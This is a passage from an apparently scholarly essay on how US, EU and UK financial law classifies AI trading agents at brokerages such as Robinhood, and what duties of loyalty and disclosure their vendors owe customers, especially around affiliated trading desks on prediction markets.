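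Robinhood makes a better argument in the contract for its employee test. It points out that it did not build or train the language model, and says that it "does not author or endorse" what the agent writes. The agent carries out strategies that the user configures and authorises, so the user directs the trading. On this view, Robinhood supplies a more convenient order screen.

The wording about authoring and endorsing resembles a test that American regulators already use for outside content on a firm's website. They hold the firm responsible if it helped to prepare the content or endorsed it. Robinhood supplies the tools, skills and memory that shape the agent's sentences, though it does not write them. DXRG found that such choices affect what agents trade, since its own agents favoured the contracts that its software listed. A platform that decides what the model sees therefore helps to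 prepare its recommendations.

Robinhood's descriptions of its products also vary. It classifies the agentic account as "self-directed", but at the May launch Robinhood (2026) warned that the product works differently from "traditional self-directed investing". The later product page compares it only with "traditional investing". In September, Robinhood advertised agents that can "trade on your behalf around the clock". Acting on another person's behalf is part of the legal definition of an agent, although a court would give more weight to how the product works than to a slogan.

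Robinhood's Cortex Assistant, an AI tool for subscribers, fills in an order and waits for the customer to check and confirm it. Robinhood says in its February 2026 terms that the assistant gives no advice or recommendations, which is reasonable when the customer has described the order. Its advisory subsidiary, by contrast, signs an agreement to provide "discretionary investment management", under which Robinhood itself directs the investments. An in-app agent with approvals switched off does a similar job to the subsidiary, but under the terms of a self-directed account.

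The strongest point in Robinhood's favour is that its customers can give an agent very precise orders. If a customer writes 40 rules covering every purchase and sale, the software that follows them is not giving advice in any useful sense. But this argument depends on what the customer has written, so it can't cover every customer with an agentic account.

### Exemptions for passive software

In spring 2026, staff at both federal regulators said that some software firms could help people trade without registering as brokers. These statements are the closest thing to an official view of when software stops being just a tool. In both, staff assumed that the customer chooses the trade.

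The SEC staff's statement of 13 April appears in full in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026). It covers websites and apps that turn a trade the user has described into code, which the user then signs and sends from their own crypto wallet. The staff will not object if the provider stays unregistered, provided that it meets a long list of conditions, including these:

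- It does not urge users to make any particular trade, recommend investments or route orders.
- It has no discretion over the trades.
- Its software prepares trades using only objective parameters that it discloses in advance and that others can verify.
- It charges a fixed fee that does not depend on the product, venue or counterparty.
- If it or an affiliate runs a venue, it says so clearly and connects to the venue on the same terms as outside interfaces.

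An AI agent that chooses trades fails the condition on discretion. It would also have trouble meeting the condition on verifiable parameters, because the models that DXRG tested often changed their decisions when asked the same question again, so nobody could work out the right output from a published rule.

The statement applies only to crypto assets that are securities, and it lapses after five years unless the SEC acts sooner. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and banks, objected in June. Its *Staff Statement Regarding Broker-Dealer Registration of CUIs* (2026) called the statement a major change in how the SEC reads the definition of a broker and asked for formal rules. SIFMA's members compete with unregistered apps, so they have an interest in objecting. Its practical objection is harder to dismiss. If these apps stay outside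 the SEC's surveillance, the SEC may not find out about harm to investors until after it happens.

CFTC staff had taken a similar step on 17 March. According to Cooley's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application* (2026), they told Phantom, a crypto wallet maker, that they would not recommend enforcement if it failed to register as an introducing broker, a firm that brings in customers' orders for others to execute. Phantom planned to give users access to event contracts and perpetuals. Lofchie's *CFTC Grants IB Registration Relief for Crypto Wallet Software Provider* explains that the company promised to remain passive and not to hold customers' assets, issue express buy or sell signals, or decide where orders went.

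Katten's *Technology Service Vendors* notes that the CFTC has exempted some passive technology firms since 2002. But the new letter lets Phantom charge users for each trade and take a share of the venues' revenue, both of which the older letters prohibited, according to Manatt's *The CFTC Just Drew a Line Between Wallets and Brokers*. The relief comes with ten conditions and lasts until the CFTC adopts a rule or guidance on the subject.

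The SEC staff also allow a fee for each trade, although they prohibit payment for order flow. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) points out that the SEC had long treated fees per trade as a "hallmark" of a broker. They made some sense as a warning sign, because they give a firm a reason to encourage trading. The staff now put more weight on whether the firm influences the choice of trade. A vendor that adds an agent to an exempt app would still have a reason to encourage trading and would gain the power to do so, so it should lose the exemption.

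### A customer connects their own agent

Suppose a customer asks ChatGPT to manage $1,000 in a linked Robinhood account. Robinhood did not choose the model or write the customer's instructions, and it says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. Under the existing tests, Robinhood is probably only a broker executing orders.

Robinhood's position isn't perfect, because its help page lists compatible AI products and suggests instructions to give them. Carolan asks whether supporting a particular agent implies that the firm approves of it. Listing technical instructions for about seven products seems a weak form of approval, but a "featured agent" chosen by Robinhood would be a stronger one.

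The developer might be an adviser, since it charges for a service that gives personal advice about securities and then trades on that advice. It would reply that it sells general-purpose software, which the customer chose to use for trading. If that argument succeeds, nobody owes this customer a fiduciary duty. That result is harsh but not absurd, since the customer set up the arrangement and no firm offered to manage the money.

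### "Buy $200 of Ford stock"

Suppose a customer gives this instruction, one of Roberts's examples, to Robinhood's in-app agent. The customer has chosen the company and the amount, which leaves the agent to choose at most the order type and timing. The SEC's 2019 view allows a broker to make those choices. Robinhood therefore owes the duties of a broker executing an order, and its claim that it isn't giving advice is sound.

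The agent could change this simply by replying that Ford looks expensive and General Motors would be a better purchase, because that reply names a particular share and gives the customer a reason to act. A human broker who sent the same message would have made a recommendation. Robinhood could reduce this risk by instructing the agent not to comment on orders, but then the agent couldn't warn a customer about an obvious mistake.

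### "Find opportunities overnight"

Robinhood itself suggests this use in its announcement of the planned Loops, which gives the example of "a continuous overnight strategy to look for opportunities while you sleep". A customer who gives this instruction expresses a wish to make money but no view on what to buy.

When approvals are on, the agent proposes each trade to the customer before making it, such as buying $300 of a certain share. If Robinhood is responsible for what the agent writes, the proposal is a recommendation and Regulation Best Interest should apply. The recommendation is highly tailored if the agent has read the customer's other accounts.

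When approvals are off, the agent decides what to buy, how much and when. The separate account and the limits on trade size cap the customer's exposure, but they do not restrict which shares the agent can choose. This looks like unlimited discretion, which the SEC considers too broad for the exclusion that keeps brokers from being treated as investment advisers. Robinhood would then be an investment adviser if it receives compensation, which for the SEC includes commissions as well as advisory fees.

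Robinhood's best reply is that the customer can stop the agent at any time and has agreed to direct the strategy. But human managers have discretion even though their clients can withdraw their money whenever they like. The reply would be stronger if Robinhood required customers to name the shares, the conditions for buying and a maximum number of trades before switching approvals off. An agent that worked within those limits might count as a broker rather than an adviser.

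If the agent were looking for event contracts instead of shares, the SEC's rules would mostly not apply. Robinhood could argue that the advice was incidental to its futures business. The customer would have delegated the same decisions, on a type of market where most people have lost money, but might have a weaker claim to an adviser's loyalty.

### A start-up sells a ready-made agent

A hypothetical start-up charges $20 a month for an agent that trades event contracts. The customer funds a wallet and presses a button, and the agent then trades using the start-up's strategy. The company is not a broker or a futures merchant, so it can't call its advice incidental to either business. Because its agent trades without the customer's specific approval, the company directs accounts and can't use the exception for untailored advice. If it advertises to the public, it can't use the exception for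 small advisers either.

On these facts, the start-up looks like a commodity trading adviser. After *Vartuli*, it is also hard to argue that the start-up merely sells software. Phantom's exemption would not help, because it covers the duty to register as an introducing broker and depends on Phantom not giving trading signals.

The start-up could weaken the case against it by publishing free code that customers can change and run on their own computers. It would then receive no compensation from them and have no control over their accounts. A fee built into each trade, or a token whose price rises with use of the agent, might still count as profit. Of the firms in these four cases, the start-up would have the clearest legal position, but it may also be the hardest for regulators to reach.

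### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman led a group of House Democrats in asking the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about AI agents at brokerages. Office of Rep. Bill Foster's *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026) lists eight signers. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), contains 13 questions, and four of them concern status and duties:

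- Question 4 asks what obligations and liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors.
- Question 6 asks whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest.
- Question 7 asks when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or associated person.
- Question 8 asks whether agents, or the people who provide or control them, must act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts, keep records and accept fiduciary duties.

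The signers also ask whether the SEC approved any of these products before launch, and whether it needs new powers from Congress. They also raise questions about safeguards, customers' data, agents that act on false information, and the danger that many agents will make the same trades at once.

Question 8 is well framed because it includes whoever controls the agent, so a firm could not answer it by saying that software is not a legal person. Question 6 already looks a little dated because the signers wrote when Robinhood's customers had to bring their own agents. Robinhood has since begun to supply one.

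The letter also went to only one regulator. The signers mention event contracts and futures as products that agents may trade later, but their questions are about securities law. Even complete answers would do little to clarify who owes which duties to a customer whose agent trades on a prediction market.

The signers asked for replies by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post written with AI assistance, found no public reply as of 13 August, and none appears to have come out since. The post notes that the signers belonged to the minority party and could not compel an answer, and that the SEC may have replied privately.

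Atkins had already said in a speech in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. The blog argues that this principle settles only the easy case, in which a broker builds the agent itself. The principle probably also covers Robinhood's in-app agent, which runs on someone else's model, because Robinhood deployed it by putting it in the app, giving it tools and offering it to customers. The principle is much less helpful when the customer connects an outside agent. It also doesn't specify what the firm is responsible for, which differs between a broker and an adviser.

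The CFTC has asked similar questions but has not answered them. At a forum on 28 October, its chair, Selig, asked how the rules apply to software that trades for people and who is accountable for it, using the example of a refrigerator that earns returns on its owner's ether (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He promised a "grounded" approach and invited the industry's views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

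### How the EU and Britain classify the same service

European law also distinguishes following orders from making choices, but it gives brokers less room to call their advice incidental. A firm offers an execution-only service if it carries out an order the client initiated. It gives investment advice if it makes a personal recommendation, and it provides portfolio management if it manages a client's investments at its own discretion. A firm needs permission for each of these services, and a broker that gives personal recommendations can't avoid the rules on advice by showing that most of its business is execution.

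Regulators have applied these categories to copy trading, in which a platform automatically repeats another trader's orders in the customer's account. In 2012 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, said that automatically executing someone else's trading signals can amount to portfolio management when the client takes no action on individual trades. It repeated this approach in its 2023 guidance for supervisors. If the client has to approve each trade, the service may be investment advice but is not portfolio management. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) likewise treats copying without manual input from the customer as a form of investment management.

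The treatment of copy trading weakens the argument that an agent's decisions belong to an outside model. A copy-trading platform does not choose the trades either, and the trader being copied may have no connection with it beyond an account. The platform still counts as the manager because it turns that trader's decisions into orders for customers who made no decision themselves. By the same reasoning, a platform that hosts an agent and lets it trade overnight without the customer's approval would be managing a portfolio, whoever built the model.

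The comparison with copy trading has limits. Someone who copies a trader accepts whatever that trader does next, while a customer who writes the ROAR rule already knows what the agent will buy and when. The rule is more like a standing order, and a platform that carries it out should remain an execution-only firm. A customer's own agent is also different, because the platform receives finished orders from software the customer controls.

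Neither ESMA nor the FCA seems to have said how it would classify AI agents. Carolan reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, wants accountability to stay clear and thinks the FCA's framework will have to adapt. A paper about agents that make payments, co-written by the FCA's head of innovation, suggests a "know your agent" check to establish whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how that authority is documented, what records exist and who is liable. A broker could usefully ask these questions about every connected agent, including those it does not manage. In Britain, the Consumer Duty may apply to the broker however the agent is classified.

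The classification matters less for zero-sum products that firms can't sell to ordinary customers at all. The FCA has banned the sale of binary options to retail customers since 2019 and of crypto derivatives, including perpetuals, since 2021. EU countries restrict binary options too, and an event contract on the price of Bitcoin looks much like one. The EU also requires firms that manage portfolios of crypto assets to be licensed even when the customer owns the coins outright, a requirement American law still lacks. In Britain, sports contracts are generally bets, so a firm whose agent picked them would have to deal with the Gambling Commission, and its customers could not rely on the rules for portfolio managers.

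## Loyalty: whose interest the agent must serve

A firm's legal status also determines how strict its duty of loyalty is. Laws differ mainly in how they treat conflicts of interest, where the firm could gain something that might tempt it to act against the customer's interest. The strictest laws prohibit conflicts, others allow them if the customer understands and agrees to them, and the weakest require only that the firm disclose them.

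Suppose the vendor of a trading agent has an affiliated trading desk. If the law prohibits conflicts, the agent can't trade with the desk. If the law requires consent, the agent can trade with the desk once the customer has agreed. If it requires only disclosure, the vendor has to mention the desk, and a customer who objects can only stop using the agent.

### From trustees to advisers

Trustees, who manage property for someone else, face the strictest rule. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have obtained the renewal. If a trustee buys trust property for himself, the beneficiary can cancel the sale even if the price was fair. Such a deal is allowed if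 the person who created the trust authorised it in advance, a court approves it, or the beneficiary consents.

Agency law starts from a similar prohibition but relies more on consent. Under section 8.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Sections 8.02 to 8.05 prohibit specific kinds of disloyalty, such as using the agent's position to profit from a third party, dealing with the principal as an adverse party, and misusing the principal's confidential information. Section 8.06 lifts these prohibitions if the principal consents and the agent acts in good faith, discloses the facts that would affect the principal's judgement, and deals fairly. The consent must cover a specific act or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect. A customer could therefore agree to let an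 agent buy event contracts from the vendor's desk, but a clause accepting every possible conflict would probably not bind the customer.

The leading case on American investment advisers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). Capital Gains sent a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares in a company, recommended them as a long-term investment, and soon afterwards sold its own holding at a profit. It argued that it honestly believed its advice. The Court held that this was irrelevant, and that the SEC could force Capital Gains to disclose the practice without proving that it meant to harm subscribers or that anyone had lost money. The Court concluded that Congress wanted "to eliminate, or at least to expose" advisers' conflicts, including those that influence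 an adviser unconsciously. This reasoning suits software well because it does not require proof of what an agent intended.

The Court left open whether disclosing a conflict of interest is always enough. The Committee for the Fiduciary Standard's *SEC vs. Capital Gains Research Bureau Misconstrued* (2013) argues that it is not. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), which also covers robo-advisers, requires an adviser to either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Even then, the advice must be in the client's best interest.

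Clients can consent to a conflict of interest implicitly, for example by keeping an account open, and the adviser does not have to check that they understood it. But the adviser can't rely on a client's consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand the conflict. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary customer, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until it can be explained.

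### Consent to each trade

Advisers face a stricter rule when they trade with their own clients. Section 206(3) of the Advisers Act prohibits an adviser from knowingly buying a security from a client, or selling one to a client, for its own account unless it tells the client so in writing and gets consent before the transaction is complete. The SEC requires separate consent for each trade, but said in 1998 that the client could give it after the trade is executed, as long as it has not settled. Shares now settle on the next business day, so an agent that bought shares from its vendor's desk would need the customer's consent by then. If an agent made 48 such trades a day, the rate of DXRG's memecoin agents on their most active setting, the customer would have to answer 48 requests a day.

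From 2007 to 2016, the SEC let firms registered as both brokers and advisers obtain this consent orally. The relaxed rule generally excluded accounts over which the firm had discretion, so it would not have helped an agent that trades overnight.

Section 206(3) would rarely stop an agent from trading with an affiliated desk on a prediction market. It covers only securities, and it applies only if the adviser knows who is on the other side of a trade, which exchanges normally keep hidden. SEC staff extend it to companies under common control with the adviser, but these would probably not include a business partner such as Susquehanna, which owns an exchange jointly with Robinhood.

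### What brokers owe under Regulation Best Interest

The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a guide for small firms, lists the regulation's four obligations:

- **Disclosure:** The broker tells the customer in writing, no later than the recommendation, the important facts about the relationship and the broker's conflicts.
- **Care:** The broker understands what it is recommending, and has good reason to believe that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest and does not put the broker's interest ahead.
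- **Conflict of interest:** The broker has written policies for finding conflicts and disclosing or eliminating them. It must reduce some conflicts and eliminate others, such as short-term sales contests for particular securities.
- **Compliance:** The broker has written policies for following the rule as a whole.

The regulation does not require the customer to consent to a conflict, so on this point it is mainly a disclosure rule, though the obligation of care adds some substantive requirements. In December 2023, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said brokers and advisers "cannot address these conflicts of interest through disclosure alone" (Jim Hamilton Blog, 2023).

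SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest* notes that the SEC prohibited brokers from putting their own interest "ahead of" the customer's, but did not adopt stricter wording that required advice "without regard to" the broker's interest. So when two trades are equally good for the customer, a broker can apparently choose the one that earns it more.

The regulation also has a gap when software makes the recommendation. The duty to reduce conflicts covers incentives that could tempt a "natural person" who works for the broker, such as a salesman on commission. An AI agent is not a natural person, so if its instructions favour products that make money for the firm, the firm may only have to disclose the conflict and meet the obligation of care. The duty to reduce conflicts might still apply if a manager's bonus depends on how much the agents trade.

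### Futures brokers and exchanges

Commodity law also restricts firms that trade opposite their customers. Under CFTC rules, a futures broker may not knowingly take the other side of a customer's order without the customer's prior consent, and even then the trade must follow the exchange's rules. Brokers usually collect this consent once, when the customer opens an account. Congress has banned "bucketing", in which a broker keeps an order for itself instead of sending it to the exchange.

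These rules bind brokers but do little to constrain an exchange's own trading desk. A desk such as Kalshi Trading posts prices for everyone to see, so it does not need to know of a customer's order in advance. The exchange must have rules to minimise conflicts of interest in its own decisions, but it does not need each customer's consent to the desk's trades.

The ban on fraud by commodity trading advisers is worded much like the one in the Advisers Act, so a court could apply the reasoning of *Capital Gains* to them. But Congress enacted no equivalent of that Act's section 206(3) for them, so the law requires less consent for event contracts, which are zero-sum, than for shares.

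| Law | When an agent may trade with an affiliated desk |
|---|---|
| Trust law | Only if the trust's terms, a court or the beneficiary allows it |
| Agency law | After informed consent to the trade or to that type of trade |
| Advisers Act | After consent to each trade if section 206(3) applies; otherwise, after general informed consent |
| CFTC rules for brokers | After prior consent, usually given once |
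| Regulation Best Interest | After disclosure, if the recommendation is in the customer's best interest |

### Can a loyal agent trade with an affiliated desk?

Someone who thinks the law should ban these trades outright could argue as follows:

1. A loyal agent does not use the customer's money to benefit its vendor at the customer's expense.
2. On a zero-sum venue, whatever the affiliated desk wins from a trade, the customer loses.
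3. The vendor benefits from the desk's winnings.
4. Customers cannot give real consent to trades that an agent makes on its own.
5. Therefore, a loyal agent never trades with the desk.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute because it does little more than define loyalty. Premise 2 is true but proves less than it seems to, because somebody has to take the other side of every trade. Suppose an agent has decided to buy 100 contracts, which the desk offers at 51 cents each when the best outside price is 52. The contracts will pay the same whoever sells them, so the customer saves $1 by buying from the desk. A ban on buying from the desk would protect the customer from a conflict of interest but make this trade more expensive.

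An auditor could check this saving by comparing each trade with the best outside price at that moment. When advisers choose where to send clients' orders, the SEC already expects them to review the results "periodically and systematically". It also lets them use an affiliated broker if the client gives informed consent.

But such an audit can't show whether the agent should have bought the contracts. If they were worth 45 cents each, the customer would lose $7.75 on average, including Kalshi's $1.75 fee, and the desk would gain $6 before its own costs. The audit would still show a $1 saving. The conflict is therefore most dangerous when the agent chooses what to trade. An agent that only carries out the customer's orders has much less room to favour the desk.

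Premise 3 holds whenever the vendor and the desk have the same owner. It can also hold without common ownership, as it did in FXCM's arrangement with its market maker. Kalshi says its trading arm works as a separate team. Separation can stop the desk's staff from reading customers' instructions. A desk that knew an agent would buy after every 2% fall could raise its price just before the agent bought. But even with separate teams, the owner still receives income from both the vendor and the desk.

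An agent on an anonymous exchange can't favour the desk on individual orders, because it doesn't know which prices the desk has posted. The vendor could still steer its agents towards the markets where the desk is most active, for example by choosing which contracts its software shows them.

Premise 4 is too broad, because a customer might have a good reason to accept the desk as a counterparty, especially in a thin market. If removing the desk widened the spread from 2 cents to 10, the cost of buying 100 contracts worth 50 cents each would rise by about $4. A customer who knows this and agrees to trade with the desk has given real consent.

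Few customers will know it, though, and an agent that asked before every trade could not work overnight. In 1948, the SEC revoked the registration of Arleen Hughes, an adviser who sold clients securities from her own account. Her clients had signed an agreement, but the agreement left out essential facts and some of them did not understand it. The SEC expected her to tell clients the best price available elsewhere and what she had paid. A desk could hardly tell customers in advance what it paid for thousands of event contracts.

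A vendor could instead let customers refuse to trade with the desk and still use the agent. Exchanges already have tools that stop a firm's orders from matching with each other, and could adapt them to stop a customer's orders from matching with the desk's. If the vendor also published how much the desk had won from customers who agreed to trade with it, customers' consent would be better informed.

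The argument for a total ban therefore fails, but it supports a narrower rule. A vendor with an affiliated desk should have to show both that each price was good and that the desk did not influence which trades the agent chose. Trust lawyers have debated a similar compromise. In 2005, the Yale law professor John Langbein argued that trustees should be able to defend a conflicted deal by proving it was in the beneficiary's best interest, partly because modern records make wrongdoing harder to hide. Melanie Leslie replied that beneficiaries are poor at monitoring trustees and that a strict ban deters misconduct more cheaply. The U.S. Supreme Court had raised a similar worry in an older passage that it quoted in *Capital Gains*: "If that should be improper it probably would be hidden".

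Trading agents give Langbein's side some new support, because a vendor can record every input and order and rerun the same agent with the desk's interest removed. But the vendor would need to rely on such tests rather than on agents' own explanations, which are a poor guide to why they trade.

### When both customers use the same agent

A vendor with no trading desk can still have divided loyalties, because its customers may trade with each other. Suppose Ann's agent buys 100 contracts at 51 cents from Ben, whose agent comes from the same vendor. If the vendor improves Ann's agent so that it pays only 50 cents, she gains $1 and Ben loses $1. The vendor can help both of them only by reducing the $2.19 they pay in fees, most surely by having their agents not make the trade.

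The Restatement lets one agent act for both sides of a deal if it tells each side that it is doing so, discloses the facts that would affect their judgement and deals fairly with both. This is difficult when those facts are confidential. If Ann has told the agent she shares with Ben that she would pay up to 55 cents, Ben would like to know, but telling him would break her confidence. Estate agents who represent both the buyer and the seller of a house have the same problem, and some American states don't allow them to represent both.

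Investment advisers face rules for "cross trades" between clients. An SEC rule lets an adviser act as broker for both sides with a client's standing consent, but not if the adviser recommended the trade to both sides. Mutual funds with the same adviser can trade with each other if they use an independent market price and pay no brokerage commission. American pension law largely prohibits a manager from acting on both sides, with an exception for plans that have at least $100 million.

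These rules address the danger that an adviser will set a price favouring one client. On an exchange, the price comes from an open market, and the vendor may not know that two of its customers have traded with each other. Ann and Ben's trade is therefore less worrying than a private sale that one adviser arranges between two clients. A vendor can't avoid the exchange by privately matching its customers at a midpoint price, because futures brokers may not simply offset one customer's order against another's.

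Customers can also compete for the same side of a trade. In the Kalshi inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues describe, 105 contracts were on offer at 32 cents each, for a total of $33.60. If 1,000 agents each want 100 contracts, filling their orders in a random sequence gives the first customer 100, the second five and the other 998 none at that price. An equal split would give each customer about a tenth of a contract, if the exchange allowed fractional contracts.

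The SEC does not require advisers to divide opportunities equally among clients. Its draft interpretation said that an adviser must treat all clients fairly, but the SEC removed this sentence after some firms read it as prohibiting allocations that clients had agreed to. The final version lets advisers choose their own allocation method if they disclose it, obtain informed consent and still give each client advice in that client's best interest. They may not favour their own accounts over a client's, or favour clients who pay higher fees. In one case the SEC cites, the adviser Michael Breton placed trades through a master account, then kept profitable ones for himself and gave unprofitable ones to clients.

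A vendor that sells a faster agent for $30 a month may come close to breaking the rule on higher fees. If premium and standard agents compete for the same 105 contracts, the vendor is charging some customers for an advantage over its other customers, which goes beyond the normal practice of charging more for a better product. Standard customers should at least know that premium agents get to trade first.

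Loyalty to all these customers could mean equal process, though not equal results, since a zero-sum market always produces losers. Each customer's agent would get information of the same quality and an equal chance at scarce trades, and would get no information from another customer's instructions. Similarly, two English barristers from the same chambers can oppose each other in court because each is self-employed and keeps the client's information separate. Copies of a model can also serve opposing customers, provided that the vendor gives them separate memories.

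An equal process is not enough. Two agents that bet against each other at random treat both customers equally, but both customers lose money on average. An adviser must also reasonably believe that its advice is in each client's best interest, and this belief is hard to defend if the same model gives two similar customers opposite advice.

Suppose Ann's agent puts the chance of the event at 56% and Ben's at 46%, only because the model's answers vary. At a price of 51 cents, Ann expects to make $3.25 after fees and Ben expects to make $4.56. They can't both be right. The average of the two forecasts is 51%, which matches the price, so on that forecast both customers should expect to lose their fees. A loyal vendor could therefore pool its agents' forecasts before they trade, without revealing anyone's instructions, though it would lose some trading revenue.

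### The SEC's attempt to go beyond disclosure

The SEC once proposed a stricter rule for conflicts inside software. Gary Gensler (2021) had asked whether robo-advisers' algorithms were maximising investors' returns or the platforms' revenue. In 2022, the SEC brought a case against Charles Schwab over such a conflict. It said Schwab advertised a free robo-adviser whose "disciplined" method chose each portfolio, but had fixed the share held in cash in advance so that an affiliate would earn a certain amount from it. Schwab settled for $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

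The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required brokers and advisers to check whether their own interests were a factor in any technology they used to guide or predict investors' behaviour. This would have counted as a conflict even if the firm's revenue was one factor among thousands. Firms would then have had to determine whether the conflict put their interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of" it. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough.

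Under the SEC's proposal, a firm could have neutralised a conflict by giving extra weight to factors that favour the investor. A firm that could not tell whether a complex model favoured the firm would generally have had to treat the model as conflicted. The SEC suggested comparing a model's results with and without the suspect information. The proposal would also have covered trades that an adviser makes without asking the client, so it could have applied directly to an agent that trades overnight.

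The draft may not have covered affiliated desks, because its definition of a conflict included the interests of the firm and of people who work for it but did not expressly mention affiliates. The SEC asked for comments on adding them. It also said the proposal would make firms examine conflicts like Schwab's, in which an affiliate earned the money, so it may have thought the definition already covered affiliates.

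SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) dissented in *Through the Looking Glass*, objecting that the definition of technology was broad enough to include spreadsheets and that brokers and advisers already had duties to deal with conflicts. She doubted that a firm could ever do enough testing to find one conflicted factor among thousands. She also thought that small firms would give up useful technology, and questioned the SEC's estimate that a firm with complex technology would need 350 hours of work at first and 175 a year afterwards. *Algorithmic Allegiances*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, similarly calls the requirement to eliminate or neutralise conflicts "unusually exacting".

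Her objection about breadth is persuasive, since a rule about trading agents does not need to cover every spreadsheet. Her more basic objection was that the proposal abandoned disclosure and treated investors as unable to think for themselves. That objection is weaker when an agent trades without asking, because a customer who is able to judge a conflict may be asleep when it affects a trade. The testing problem is also smaller than it looks, because a firm can compare an agent's trades under different settings without understanding every factor inside the model.

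The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of leadership (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). It said that it did not intend to issue a final rule and would publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject. An insurance trade group quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* welcomed the withdrawal. Less than a year later, brokers began selling trading agents to the public.

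The withdrawal left existing duties in place. An adviser whose agent secretly favours an affiliate still breaches its duty of loyalty, and a broker that recommends bad trades to raise its revenue still breaches Regulation Best Interest. But these duties apply only if the firm is an adviser or makes a recommendation. The proposal would have covered many of a broker's other interactions with investors, including the design of its app, so it would have mattered most for firms that say their customers make all the decisions. It would not have covered firms that are only futures brokers.

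### The case for loyal AI, and its critics

Some legal scholars want duties of loyalty that do not depend on financial regulation. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies such as Facebook should be treated as "information fiduciaries". In his view, people have to trust these companies with their personal information, much as patients trust doctors, and can't check what the companies do with it. The companies should therefore owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The argument fits a trading agent better than a social network, because customers entrust the agent with money as well as information and ask it to act on their behalf.

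Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'. They also doubt that a duty of loyalty can mean much if it leaves the company's business model unchanged. They compare Facebook to a doctor who earns most of her income by letting others market things to her patients. They worry, too, that talk of loyalty will distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' size and power.

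The objection about shareholders is weak, because many investment advisers belong to listed companies, whose directors have to obey the law on clients' interests like any other law. The objection about business models is much more serious. If a platform's managers choose between versions of an agent by comparing fee revenue, the agent will come to favour the platform, even though an auditor could find no conflict in the agent itself.

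Other scholars focus on how to build loyal systems. Anthony Aguirre, Peter Reiner and colleagues have proposed "AI loyalty" as a design principle, under which developers would minimise conflicts of interest between an AI system's user and the company behind it, and make the remaining ones visible. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, describes a procedure in which the designer identifies whom the system serves, determines their best interests, and then builds and audits the system accordingly. The first step is harder when a vendor's customers trade with each other, because the vendor may owe loyalty to both sides of the same trade.

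Work on robo-advisers is closer to this problem. Sophia Duffy and Steve Parrish argued in 2021 that a robo-adviser's conflict of interest may do more damage than a human adviser's because it can affect far more clients, as the SEC noted in its proposal. Megan Ji argued in 2017 that regulators should worry less about whether software can be careful enough and more about whether it is loyal. She suggested that firms separately disclose conflicts programmed into the algorithm and conflicts that may have influenced its design. An investigator could find a programmed conflict, such as an instruction to prefer the vendor's exchange, by reading the agent's instructions. If managers set the activity slider to 4 because that setting earned the most in fees, the investigator would need their emails and test results to prove that motive.

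## Disclosure: what customers must be told

A customer can agree to a conflict of interest only after learning about it. A useful disclosure for an agent that trades on a zero-sum venue would cover five facts. No single American rule requires all five, but for each one, an existing rule or guideline comes close to covering it.

| What the customer needs to know | Closest existing rule | Main gap |
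|---|---|---|
| Who is on the other side | SEC rule on trade confirmations: the broker states whether it was the counterparty | Securities only, and after the trade |
| How each firm is paid | SEC "relationship summary": two to four pages on fees and conflicts | Brokers and advisers only, so it omits the model developer |
| What share of comparable accounts lose | CFTC rule for retail currency dealers | Omits accounts traded at someone else's discretion |
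| How the agent has performed after costs | CFTC disclosure document for commodity trading advisers | Only if the vendor has to register |
| Which defaults drive its trading | SEC staff guidance for robo-advisers (2017) | Not binding |

The disclosure document in the fourth row must include the past results of accounts the adviser directs, normally for five years. It also gives the worst monthly loss and the number of accounts that clients closed at a profit and at a loss. A start-up that sells a ready-made agent for event contracts would probably have to produce this document. Robinhood might not have to, if its advice counts as incidental to its futures business.

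The SEC staff's guidance suggests that robo-advisers describe what their algorithm does, its assumptions and limits, and any outside firm's part in building it. The guidance does not specifically mention how often the software trades by default, a setting that made a sixfold difference among DXRG's memecoin agents.

### The currency dealer's warning

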